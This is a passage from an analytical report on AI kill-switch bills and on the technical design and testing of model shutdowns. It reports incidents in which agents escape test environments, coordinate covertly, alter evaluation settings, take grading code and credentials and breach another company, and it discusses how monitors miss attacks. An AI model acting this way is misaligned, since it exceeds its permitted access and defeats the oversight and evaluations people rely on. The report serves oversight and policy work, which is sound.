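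In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

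OpenAI also reported an incident on its own research computers, in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (2026). On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on those computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Hugging Face had reported its breach several days earlier, so OpenAI was evidently still running agents capable of this.

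An official with the power to order a shutdown would have had trouble using it that week. Until OpenAI's announcement, an official relying on public reports would not have known which company to send the order to. Suspending a single account or agent would have done little against 700 of them. The order would also have had to cover the unreleased model.

ITPro reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that agents escaped test environments and breached other companies. A shutdown law that does not work for tests would therefore miss this kind of incident.

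### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the June withdrawal, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026). But the text Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, eight days before the announcement, which may be why its wording fits the break-in so badly.

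The U.S. House of Representatives text would amend the Homeland Security Act. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would run the scheme through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. A *covered technology* is any AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at prevailing US cloud prices. A company is a *covered entity* if it does all of the following:

- operates such a technology, or a system that incorporates one;
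- makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

A large cloud company that resells a covered model would probably need its own switch, because the first condition includes systems that incorporate a covered model. This is sensible, since the cloud company may control servers that the developer can't reach. Companies that provide a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

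Both thresholds have problems. The bill doesn't specify which date's cloud prices apply, so a model that took $130 million of computing to train might cost only $91 million after prices fell by 30%, and the law would no longer cover it even though it was no safer. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, which is too slow for AI. If DHS applied it to each model separately, a model released in June 2026 would have no 2025 revenue and could not be covered until January 2027. Adding up the revenue from all of a company's covered models would make more sense.

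DHS could fix much of this when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the models' capabilities and how developers distribute the weights.

### The four capabilities and the graduated response

Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to require every covered company to be able to do four things:

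- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk;
- shut the technology down.

The third ability would be valuable because a company could suspend only the accounts that show a certain pattern of use, such as agents scanning other companies' networks, instead of cutting off everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

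The bill does not explain how shutting down differs from stopping inference. Engineers would need to know whether shutting down includes ending training, deleting running copies or disabling automatic restarts. Like California's vetoed 2024 bill, it sets no time limit. DHS would not have to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down until 180 days after enactment, so companies could be subject to the binding rule for three months before seeing any guidance on how to meet it.

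The four required abilities also cover every copy of the company's technology, including copies it doesn't control. If a company earned $500 million from a hosted model and also published the weights, it would have to be able to stop inference on other people's computers, which is impossible. California had fixed the same mistake in its bill by the time its legislature voted in 2024. DHS could perhaps write an exemption, since it must consider how companies distribute weights, but Congress should just add "under its control" to the bill.

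When DHS writes the rule, it must consider requiring a graduated response, which the bill calls a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Under this framework, a company could slow the model's output, limit users' access or give the model less computing power. It could also disable one ability, suspend the model, shut it down, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. DHS doesn't have to require the framework, so it could lawfully require only an on-off switch.

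The term "deployment corrections" appears to come from a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Deployment Corrections* set out what a developer could do about a danger it discovered only after release: restrict particular users, limit how often people could use the model, remove capabilities or features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. The bill contains a measure similar to each of these.

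The requirements in H.R. 9917 omit two parts of the paper's proposal. O'Brien and colleagues covered only models that developers offer through an interface, where someone still controls access, which avoided the problem of published weights. They also treated the corrections as one stage of a longer process, from preparation to recovery. The bill includes the corrections but no duty to write an emergency plan, train staff or test the switch before an emergency.

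Suppose, for example, that 40,000 companies use a coding agent, and on 60 of their accounts it starts changing security settings without permission. The developer could suspend those 60 accounts, or 0.15% of its customers. If the behavior spreads, the developer could remove the agent's ability to change settings for everyone, and most customers could keep working. Slowing the model is a poor response to a confirmed problem like this one. If the agents are making 2,000 harmful changes an hour, cutting their speed by 90% still leaves 200 an hour, or 1,000 if engineers take five hours to look for the cause. Slowing makes sense when nobody is sure there is a problem.

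### What would trigger an order

DHS could order a company to act if it determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a *covered incident* had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
- The technology does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
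- The technology conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is a *loss-of-control scenario*, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions without authorization and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

The last two require no harm. This avoids the main weakness of California's S.B. 53, under which most events don't count until someone is hurt. But the definition of loss of control is much too broad. A shopping agent that collects loyalty points instead of finding the cheapest flight is pursuing an unintended goal, and the definition has no exception for trivial cases. The company would have to report each such incident to DHS within 15 days of learning of it. A large developer might have thousands, and would either send the agency more reports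 than it could review or decide for itself which ones mattered.

Any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so the loyalty points would not justify a shutdown, but the company would still have to do the paperwork. The definition would be better if it required actual or likely harm, or an action outside the system the agent had permission to use.

### An order, an appeal and $20 million a day

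Under the bill, a company that DHS orders to stop a model must preserve the weights and the *telemetry* (automatic records of what the model did) as soon as practicable. It must also notify operators and users, as far as it can, of the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. DHS must also report to Congress, but with no deadline, whereas the British minister would have had seven days.

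The company thinks the order is a mistake. It has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and it files a petition at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The order stays in force while DHS decides. DHS has five days, until 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March, by which time the model will have been off for a week. If DHS does nothing, the petition is automatically refused, and DHS does not have to give a reason.

The company may also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, by 30 April. It could ask the court to suspend the order while the case continues, but the bill doesn't provide for this or set a deadline for a ruling. The order doesn't expire. DHS doesn't have to state what the company must fix before it may restart, which was also a problem in June.

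It is right that a petition does not suspend an emergency order. Otherwise, a company could keep a dangerous model running for a week by filing a form. The silence rule is harder to justify. It lets the company know the status of its petition, but an agency that has shut down a major service should at least have to answer within five days.

If the company ignores the order, DHS could fine it up to $20 million a day after notice and a hearing. At that rate, 25 days of fines would total $500 million, the annual revenue of the smallest company the bill covers. Neglecting the switch or failing to report an incident could bring fines of up to $2 million a day.

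| | Smallest covered company | Very large company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from its models | $500 million | $93 billion |
| Revenue in one week | $9.6 million | $1.8 billion |
| Maximum fine for one week's defiance | $140 million | $140 million |

The larger figure is FutureSearch's forecast of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027. For the small company, a week of defiance could cost almost 15 times the revenue from its models that week. For the large company, the maximum fine would be about half a day's revenue. An order would probably stop only one of the large company's models, so obeying would cost it less than $1.8 billion. Paying the fine would still be cheaper if that model brought in more than about 8% of the company's revenue.

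Besides fines, a company could face a lawsuit by the Attorney General at DHS's request, and it would risk penalties for contempt of court if it disobeyed a judge. Most companies would probably obey anyway, as Anthropic did within hours in June. But a fixed fine is the weakest deterrent for the companies with the most powerful models, so a share of revenue would work better.

One exception could weaken the bill more than the size of the fine does. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This seems to apply to shutdown orders as well as routine duties. If a company received an order, discovered that its switch didn't work and finished the repair on day 29, it could argue that it owed nothing, although the model had run for four weeks after DHS ordered the shutdown and the fines would otherwise have reached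 $580 million.

The exception also gives companies a reason not to test their switches. The 30 days begin when a company discovers the defect, and a company that never tries its switch won't discover one until an emergency. The audit wouldn't find the defect sooner, because the bill requires one only after a company has confirmed that it carried out an order. DHS could use subpoenas to investigate earlier, but it wouldn't have to. Congress could close the gap by excluding orders from the 30-day exception and requiring a yearly test.

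### Whether the bill fits the incidents behind it

H.R. 9917 covers some models used only inside a company. The bill applies to companies that sell access to a covered technology, and an unreleased model also counts as a covered technology if it cost enough to train. On the more natural reading, OpenAI would have to be able to stop the unreleased model involved in the break-in, because it sells access to other models. A developer that sold nothing and kept its only model for its own research would be outside the bill, so DHS could not order it to stop the model, however capable or dangerous it was.

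**Escapes from a test.** An incident is covered only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". *Red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The exclusion is useful because companies would have a reason to test less if they had to report every test failure. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the break-in was not a covered incident.

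DHS could reasonably answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" is a separate category with no such condition. A court would probably side with DHS, because otherwise the exclusion would protect a company even when its test had gone badly wrong. It would still be much better to settle the question in the statute than in an emergency. One more sentence in the bill could end the exclusion as soon as a system affects any computer outside the test.

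Under the bill, DHS can give an order only if an incident "has occurred", even though the graduated response is supposed to begin when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of one. Concealment and loss of control count as incidents, so DHS could often give an order before anyone was hurt. But it could not do so based on a warning alone, even if a company's own engineers reported that a model would probably escape that night.

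In the sponsors' other example, from June, researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or caused any known damage. DHS might argue that writing attack code for a user was a goal Anthropic never intended, but that argument would make every successful misuse of a model a loss of control. On a fair reading, H.R. 9917 would not have authorized the June order, and whether it covered the July break-in would have been open to dispute.

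The bill's supporters have a better case on the duty to build a switch, which does not depend on how anyone defines an incident. Ted Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. People rarely object to an off switch in the abstract, so the figure is little help in predicting what they would think after a shutdown took away a service they used. H.R. 9917 has not become law.

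### The FRONTIER Act

A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has an emergency power that is in some ways the reverse of Lieu and Moran's. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill. It supplies the text for one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Most of the bill covers published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and it would stop states from imposing their own new duties on those subjects.

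Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving help with weapons that isn't otherwise publicly available, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

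| | H.R. 9917 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Developers subject to an order | Those earning $500 million from covered AI they offer to others | Any that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
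| Conditions for lifting it | None required | Every order must state them |
| First appeal | Petition to DHS, which may stay silent | Expedited hearing, at which the government must justify the order |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; willful violations are crimes |

The FRONTIER Act is better on the three questions that cause trouble for H.R. 9917. It expressly covers internal use and allows an order before anything has happened. The Office of Lori Trahan lists no exclusion for tests in the definition of catastrophic risk, so a company could not avoid an order by pointing out that the danger arose during an evaluation.

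It also treats the company more fairly. Commerce can act on a preliminary determination, but must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too imminent. If a final order directly followed a provisional one, the restrictions could last 135 days (45 + 90) before Commerce had to make a new finding. That is a long time to lose a model, but the company would know from the first day what it had to do to get the model back, and Commerce would have to lift the order once the company had done it.

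The harm threshold is the bill's weak point. The break-in at Hugging Face was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but Commerce would also have had to find a material risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Officials might have argued that 700 cooperating agents could have attacked a hospital or a power company next. They might also have hesitated for days while trying to estimate the harm from a danger nobody had seen before. The June order would probably have failed the test for another reason. If Anthropic was right that older models could find the same vulnerabilities, people could have gotten Fable 5's help elsewhere.

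The larger omission is a duty to be able to stop a model. The Office of Lori Trahan describes a duty to publish a framework that covers incident response, but doesn't mention this one. Commerce might add it to the minimum requirements it would write for these frameworks within 180 days. Otherwise, it could order a company to suspend a model and then learn that the company had no quick way to do so.

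Commerce would get some of its warnings from independent verification organizations. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one and give it constant access to its records. If the organization decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Three days is reasonable for a worrying test result but far too long for agents already loose on the internet, so the organization should also have to call Commerce immediately during an incident.

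Congress could combine the two bills fairly easily, taking the duty to build a switch from H.R. 9917 and the time limits, hearing and coverage of internal use from the FRONTIER Act. The trigger would need new wording that excludes an agent that merely collects loyalty points but doesn't require a risk of 50 casualties. A reasonable starting point would be an agent that breaks into an outside computer or keeps running after its developer has told it to stop.

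Passing both bills as they stand would cause confusion. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that received a DHS order under H.R. 9917 could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it. DHS would reply that it was responding to an incident, not a risk, and the model might keep running while they argued. In September the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

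## Autumn 2026: what a kill switch must reach and how to test it

Staff at an AI company would have to turn a written shutdown order into commands for thousands of machines, some of which belong to other companies. They would also have to switch off the backups meant to keep the model running. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, compared AI with a factory, where one big switch shuts off every machine. For AI, he said, such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

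### Six layers of a kill switch

A company can intervene at several points between a customer's request and the chips that answer it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that someone other than the model's developer may have technical control at one of these points. Most points also allow both narrow and broad stops, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data center. The times below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

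| Layer | Who controls it | Speed | What keeps running | What else breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new requests | Developer, and each cloud company that resells the model | Minutes | Internal use and some agents | Any service without a fallback |
| Ending running tasks | Developer, or the customer running the agent | Seconds to minutes | Programs that agents started elsewhere | Half-finished work |
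| Revoking accounts and credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds for one, days for thousands | The model | Other software using the same credentials |
| Stopping servers | Developer, cloud company or data-center operator | Minutes, or longer across companies | Copies on other machines | Other programs on those servers, and evidence in their memory |
| Cutting power | Operator inside the building, utility outside it | Seconds inside, unpredictable outside | Anything on backup power | Everything on the same circuit |
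| Securing the weights | Whoever stores a copy | Hours to days | Copies already loaded on servers | Research that uses the files |

The easiest place to start is the *gateway*, the software that receives requests and passes them to the servers. RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a guide for businesses, recommends that a closed gateway return a prepared reply instead of an error, which gives customers' software a better chance of switching to its fallback. It also recommends a single action over a 15-step procedure, which is good advice because the person using the switch may be half asleep.

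An agent on a customer's own computers usually sends each step as a new request, so it stalls when the gateway closes. An agent that the developer hosts may reach the model by an internal route, in which case engineers have to end its task separately. Some products can already stop agents selectively. For example, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

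Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent into other systems. A developer can delete its own record of a customer's password, but the password keeps working until the customer or the service that issued it invalidates it. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI could not have replaced them itself, but Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response, according to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in.

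Stopping a server is simple for whoever controls it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. The developer does not always control the server, though. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer that licenses its model to a smaller firm, which adapts it and runs the resulting agent on rented space in a shared data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to stop the agent. If the firm will not act, somebody has to either persuade the data center's operator to stop it or wait for a court order.

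Cutting power from the grid may not shut down a data center, because data centers have backup power. According to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, data centers ran on backup power for several days after a 2025 substation fire in Virginia. A cutoff inside the building, between the backup supply and the servers, would avoid this problem if the operator cooperated.

Colgan and colleagues put grid disconnection last of six escalating responses because it is the most costly and least precise. They found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. Disconnecting many sites at once could also disturb the grid. When a power line failed outside Washington, data centers drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power in about 30 seconds, and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*.

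Even after every server stops, anyone with access to the stored weights could load them again. OpenAI moved the affected versions of its model to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. Deleting the files would be more final, but investigators may need them. No measure at this layer affects weights that a developer has already published.

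### A worked example: one model in five places

Suppose a developer runs 1,760 copies of a model, each on eight chips. It has 400 copies in each of three regions. Two outside clouds run another 300 and 200, and the last 60 serve the developer's own researchers and programmers. Customers have also given the model's agents 9,000 credentials for email, calendars and payment systems.

At 2 p.m. an engineer gives the command that shuts down the developer's public service. Ten minutes later, 560 copies, almost a third of the total, are still running on the outside clouds and internal systems, which the command did not cover. The shutdown appears to have worked because the public website is down and all 1,200 copies in the three regions have stopped.

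| Where the copies run | Copies | Who has to act | Minutes until they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's three regions | 1,200 | Engineer on duty | 10 |
| Internal systems | 60 | Research staff | 15 |
| First outside cloud | 300 | Cloud's emergency desk | 25 |
| Second outside cloud | 200 | Cloud's emergency desk, after checking that the call is genuine | 70 |

The credentials take longer to disable. Suppose 6,000 work only through the developer's systems, so they become useless when those systems stop. The other 3,000 are ordinary passwords that customers typed in. If 90% of those customers change their passwords within a day, 300 passwords still work the next afternoon, and any program that an agent left on another computer could use them.

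Now suppose a researcher had loaded an experimental version of the model in the spring, forgotten about it and left four copies running. The copies are not on anyone's list, so the developer reports a complete shutdown after 70 minutes, and someone finds them six days later.

A rough measure of what a model could still do after the order is the number of copies multiplied by the minutes they run. For the 1,760 known copies, that is (1,200 × 10) + (60 × 15) + (300 × 25) + (200 × 70) = 34,400 copy-minutes. The four forgotten copies run for six days, which adds 4 × 8,640 = 34,560 copy-minutes, slightly more than the total for all the known copies.

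An inventory therefore has to come before the switch. It should list every copy and version, where it runs, who can stop it and how to reach that person at night. A list updated by hand will soon be out of date. A better method would be to encrypt the weights and make every server request a key from a central service before loading them. The service would record each copy automatically and could prevent restarts by refusing further keys.

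The developer can check the inventory against its hardware bills. The 1,760 listed copies use 14,080 chips. If the developer runs no other models and its bills show 14,112 chips in use, the 32 unexplained chips could be running four unlisted copies.

Customers need a similar list of their agents. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained in September that agents were running uncontrolled in networks where "nobody can see them or verify who built them", McEachran reported. Gottheimer was promoting the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents.

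### How long OpenAI took in July

No frontier developer appears to have published the result of a shutdown drill. The closest substitute is the timeline of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in. In August, members of Congress asked the company when it had fully stopped the agent, in a letter published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026). OpenAI's technical report gives several dates that could count as an answer:

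- 19 July: a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity in an evaluation.
- 20 July: OpenAI blocked that evaluation from running at all.
- 23 July: staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of internal models and locked its weights.
- 25 July: OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model involved, and to models derived from it.
- 29 July: staff shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

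The last known version therefore stopped ten days after the alert, and six days after staff reported that the family had been shut down. The 25 July entry also suggests that the 23 July report was incomplete, unless the report covered a narrower set of activities.

Ten days is not a fair measure of how fast OpenAI could shut down its models, because staff were still investigating and at first did not know that their agents had attacked another company. They also stopped the evaluation much sooner than they stopped the whole model family. But the discovery of another version after a reported shutdown is good evidence that a company can lose track of its own models.

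On 27 June, about three weeks before the alert of 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, so a faster kill switch would have made no difference that day.

The cleanup also shows how many separate things responders may have to stop. In the first hours of 20 July they shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. These 339 items don't include anything at Hugging Face. In September Casar was still asking what had happened to the credentials and data the models took.

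A company could avoid much of this sorting by stopping everything, but that might also stop its business. OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks after the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so a company can evidently survive a long pause in research. A company whose payments, deliveries and customer service all depend on the same agents might not survive two weeks without them.

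As of the August report, OpenAI was building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. These would let responders stop a whole group at once and leave the rest running.

### Shutoffs built into chips and data centers

A shutoff in the hardware would work even if the company running the model refused to help. Only a few companies design the most advanced AI chips, so regulators would have few to deal with. This was one reason a report from several universities favored chip-level controls, according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*.

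In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid authorization, called an "operating license". Nitzberg suggests a version in which every data-center chip would stop unless it received a message every minute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists limits on the connections between chips, to make it harder to combine them for one large task, and ways of telling from outside what kind of work a data center is doing.

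None of this is ready to serve as an emergency stop for frontier models. Versions of the licensing technology exist, but CNAS says engineers would have to harden them against determined attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to agree to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip. The system would not cover chips already in service unless their makers could add the control through a software update, so a rule passed in 2027 might not cover most data centers for years.

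The length of the license creates a further problem. With a one-minute license, officials could stop a chip within a minute by withholding the next message, but a two-minute breakdown of the license service would also stop every chip relying on it. With a 24-hour license renewed every few minutes, chips could keep running through a breakdown of almost a full day, but they could also run for up to 24 hours after officials decided to stop them.

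If a license works only by expiring, making it long enough to survive a breakdown delays stopping by about the same amount of time. A better design would combine a long license with a separate stop command that acts immediately. The license's expiry would then matter only if the command did not get through.

Hardware shutoffs are also indiscriminate. Withholding a chip's license stops whatever the chip is running, whether that is the dangerous model or a hospital's scan-reading software. Officials would need the same inventory to know which chips were running the model.

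Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objected that such mechanisms would raise costs for American chipmakers and that users at home and abroad would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. The cost is hard to judge without a finished design. The fear looks more reasonable now than in 2024, given what happened to Fable 5 in June 2026. A foreign buyer would probably want some say over who sends the messages.

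### False alarms and forged orders

A switch that can stop a model everywhere is also a good target for an attacker. Somebody who forged an order, or stole the key used to sign stop commands, could shut down thousands of businesses without breaking into any of them. Before the company obeys an order, it should call the authority back on a number it already has. Stopping the whole public service should require keys from two people on the same shift. These checks may delay a shutdown by a few minutes. One person should be enough to stop a single agent, because a mistake does little damage.

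False alarms are likely to be more common than attacks. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous. It catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions. Staff would get about 1,008 alarms a day, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real. Most customers would never notice if each alarm paused one session, but the service would hardly ever run if each alarm stopped the model.

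Automatic stops are therefore much easier to justify when they are narrow. OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a check that can stop a single conversation, and warns that the check can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Anthropic tested its own monitor by running 40 specially designed simulated attacks ten times each, according to Axios. The monitor never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. These attacks were probably harder to spot than most real faults, but a company cannot rely on an automatic stop that depends on a monitor like this.

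For wider stops, OpenAI currently relies on people. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for an hour after it was detected, which is longer than Knight Capital's trading disaster lasted.

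The rule is still an improvement. In June, on-call staff could see that the activity was real and decide it was not serious enough to stop. Under the new rule, an alert about real activity should lead to a pause whether or not the activity looks serious. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, an hour's delay would not have mattered in July.

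In a letter of 2 September to Representatives Casar and Doris Matsui, OpenAI said its engineers were developing automated shutdown capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI is also working on a more modest step that would end an evaluation if the people alerted don't respond within a short time. This seems the best place to begin, because a false alarm during an evaluation would waste some research time, and the automatic stop would act only when nobody was there to decide.

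### How to test a kill switch

There is no overarching design standard for AI kill switches, according to TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, so an inspector could not simply check one against a list of specifications. It would be easier to measure what the switch does. A drill should time four things separately:

- from the alarm to the decision to stop;
- from the decision to the refusal of new requests;
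- from the decision to the moment the last copy stops;
- from the decision to restart until normal service returns.

The time until the last copy stops is the best single measure, because an average can hide a serious failure. In the worked example, more than 99% of the copies stopped within 70 minutes, but four ran for another six days. Restart time also matters, because staff will hesitate to use the switch if they know that a mistaken stop means nine hours without service.

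A company can test part of the switch by shutting down one region at a quiet hour while the others take over its traffic. This uses real servers with little disruption to customers. But stopping each region in turn does not show that staff could stop all of them at once, and the test leaves out cloud providers unless they take part.

The company could test everything at once by placing a small, harmless stand-in model wherever the real one runs, then ordering every stand-in shut down. The drill would involve the same gateways, telephone calls and cloud companies without interrupting service to customers. It would not show how the systems behave when thousands of busy servers stop together, so the company would still need the partial shutdowns.

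Inspectors could also use the stand-in to test the inventory. They would start copies of it at randomly chosen places in the company's systems, without telling the staff responsible for the switch, and see which ones the shutdown reached. If it reached all 20 hidden copies, the inspectors could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such copies. With 60 hidden copies and none missed, the figure falls to about 5%. A handful of copies would therefore show little, but starting 60 small programs takes few resources.

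Some drills should be unannounced and begin with a realistic alarm, with the staff on duty deciding whether to use the kill switch. Vermeer told Hall that incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one", because stopping loses a company money and weakens its competitive position. Although a drill cannot remove that pressure, it can show whether the person on shift believes they have permission to act.

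Outsiders should confirm the result, as Newsom's November recommendations for verified shutdown protocols imply. The company's dashboard covers only the copies the company knows about, so inspectors need evidence from elsewhere, such as cloud companies' records, network traffic and the servers' electricity use. A stopped server may still use some power, but much less than one answering requests.

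A regulator without drill results would have to guess at a time limit for shutdowns. It could first require companies to report the time until the last copy stops, then set a limit once several had reported. These measurements would be useful even before there was a limit. In the worked example, the second cloud took 70 minutes and every other known copy had stopped within 25, so the cheapest improvement would be a contract requiring that cloud to act within 15 minutes. The lawyer Monique Bhargava told TechTarget that some companies already ask their AI vendors for similar rights to stop a model. A developer could ask its cloud providers for the same rights.

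## September to December 2026: California's plan and the dispute over who decides

A company could pass every drill and still refuse to use its kill switch when an official thinks it should. In the autumn of 2026, California began planning a law for that situation. The state has more leverage than most governments because, by its own count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there.

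### The September order

Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits;
- having the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file independently verified;
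- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent verification organization checking "on an ongoing basis" that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, such as those reported that summer.

The agency had to consider whether each change was technically feasible and likely to work. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that nobody yet had to build a kill switch.

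The ongoing check is the best idea in the order, because developers keep starting new copies of their models, and a switch that reaches every copy in January may miss some by March. But California doesn't have the checkers yet, and the agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for becoming an independent verification organization. A kill-switch law that passed quickly could take effect before anyone had qualified to check compliance.

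### What the November report recommends

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The agency had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on legal systems for AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of science.

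The Governor of California said companies would have to develop verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can stop a model. This requirement is much stronger than the 2025 idea of having them disclose whether they could. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) said the report describes several layers of intervention instead of a single on-off switch.

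According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Giving the company the first chance to act is sensible, but a refusal can be hard to recognize. A company that tells officials it is still investigating has not refused, yet its AI agents may keep running for hours. The law could treat an hour without action as a refusal, which would match the limit OpenAI now sets for its own staff.

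The governor's announcement doesn't name the official who would give the order, set a maximum duration for it or mention court review. A bill would have to resolve all three. The Office of Emergency Services is probably the best choice to give the order, because it already receives incident reports and has staff used to emergencies. The attorney general would be an awkward choice while suing OpenAI, since any order to the company would look like pressure to settle.

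According to Newsweek, the report would also cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. Even that would be too slow if the state had to decide the same night whether to stop a model.

A separate recommendation would let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap would apply before anything went wrong, so officials would have more time to hear evidence than before a shutdown.

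### Reactions and the legislative calendar

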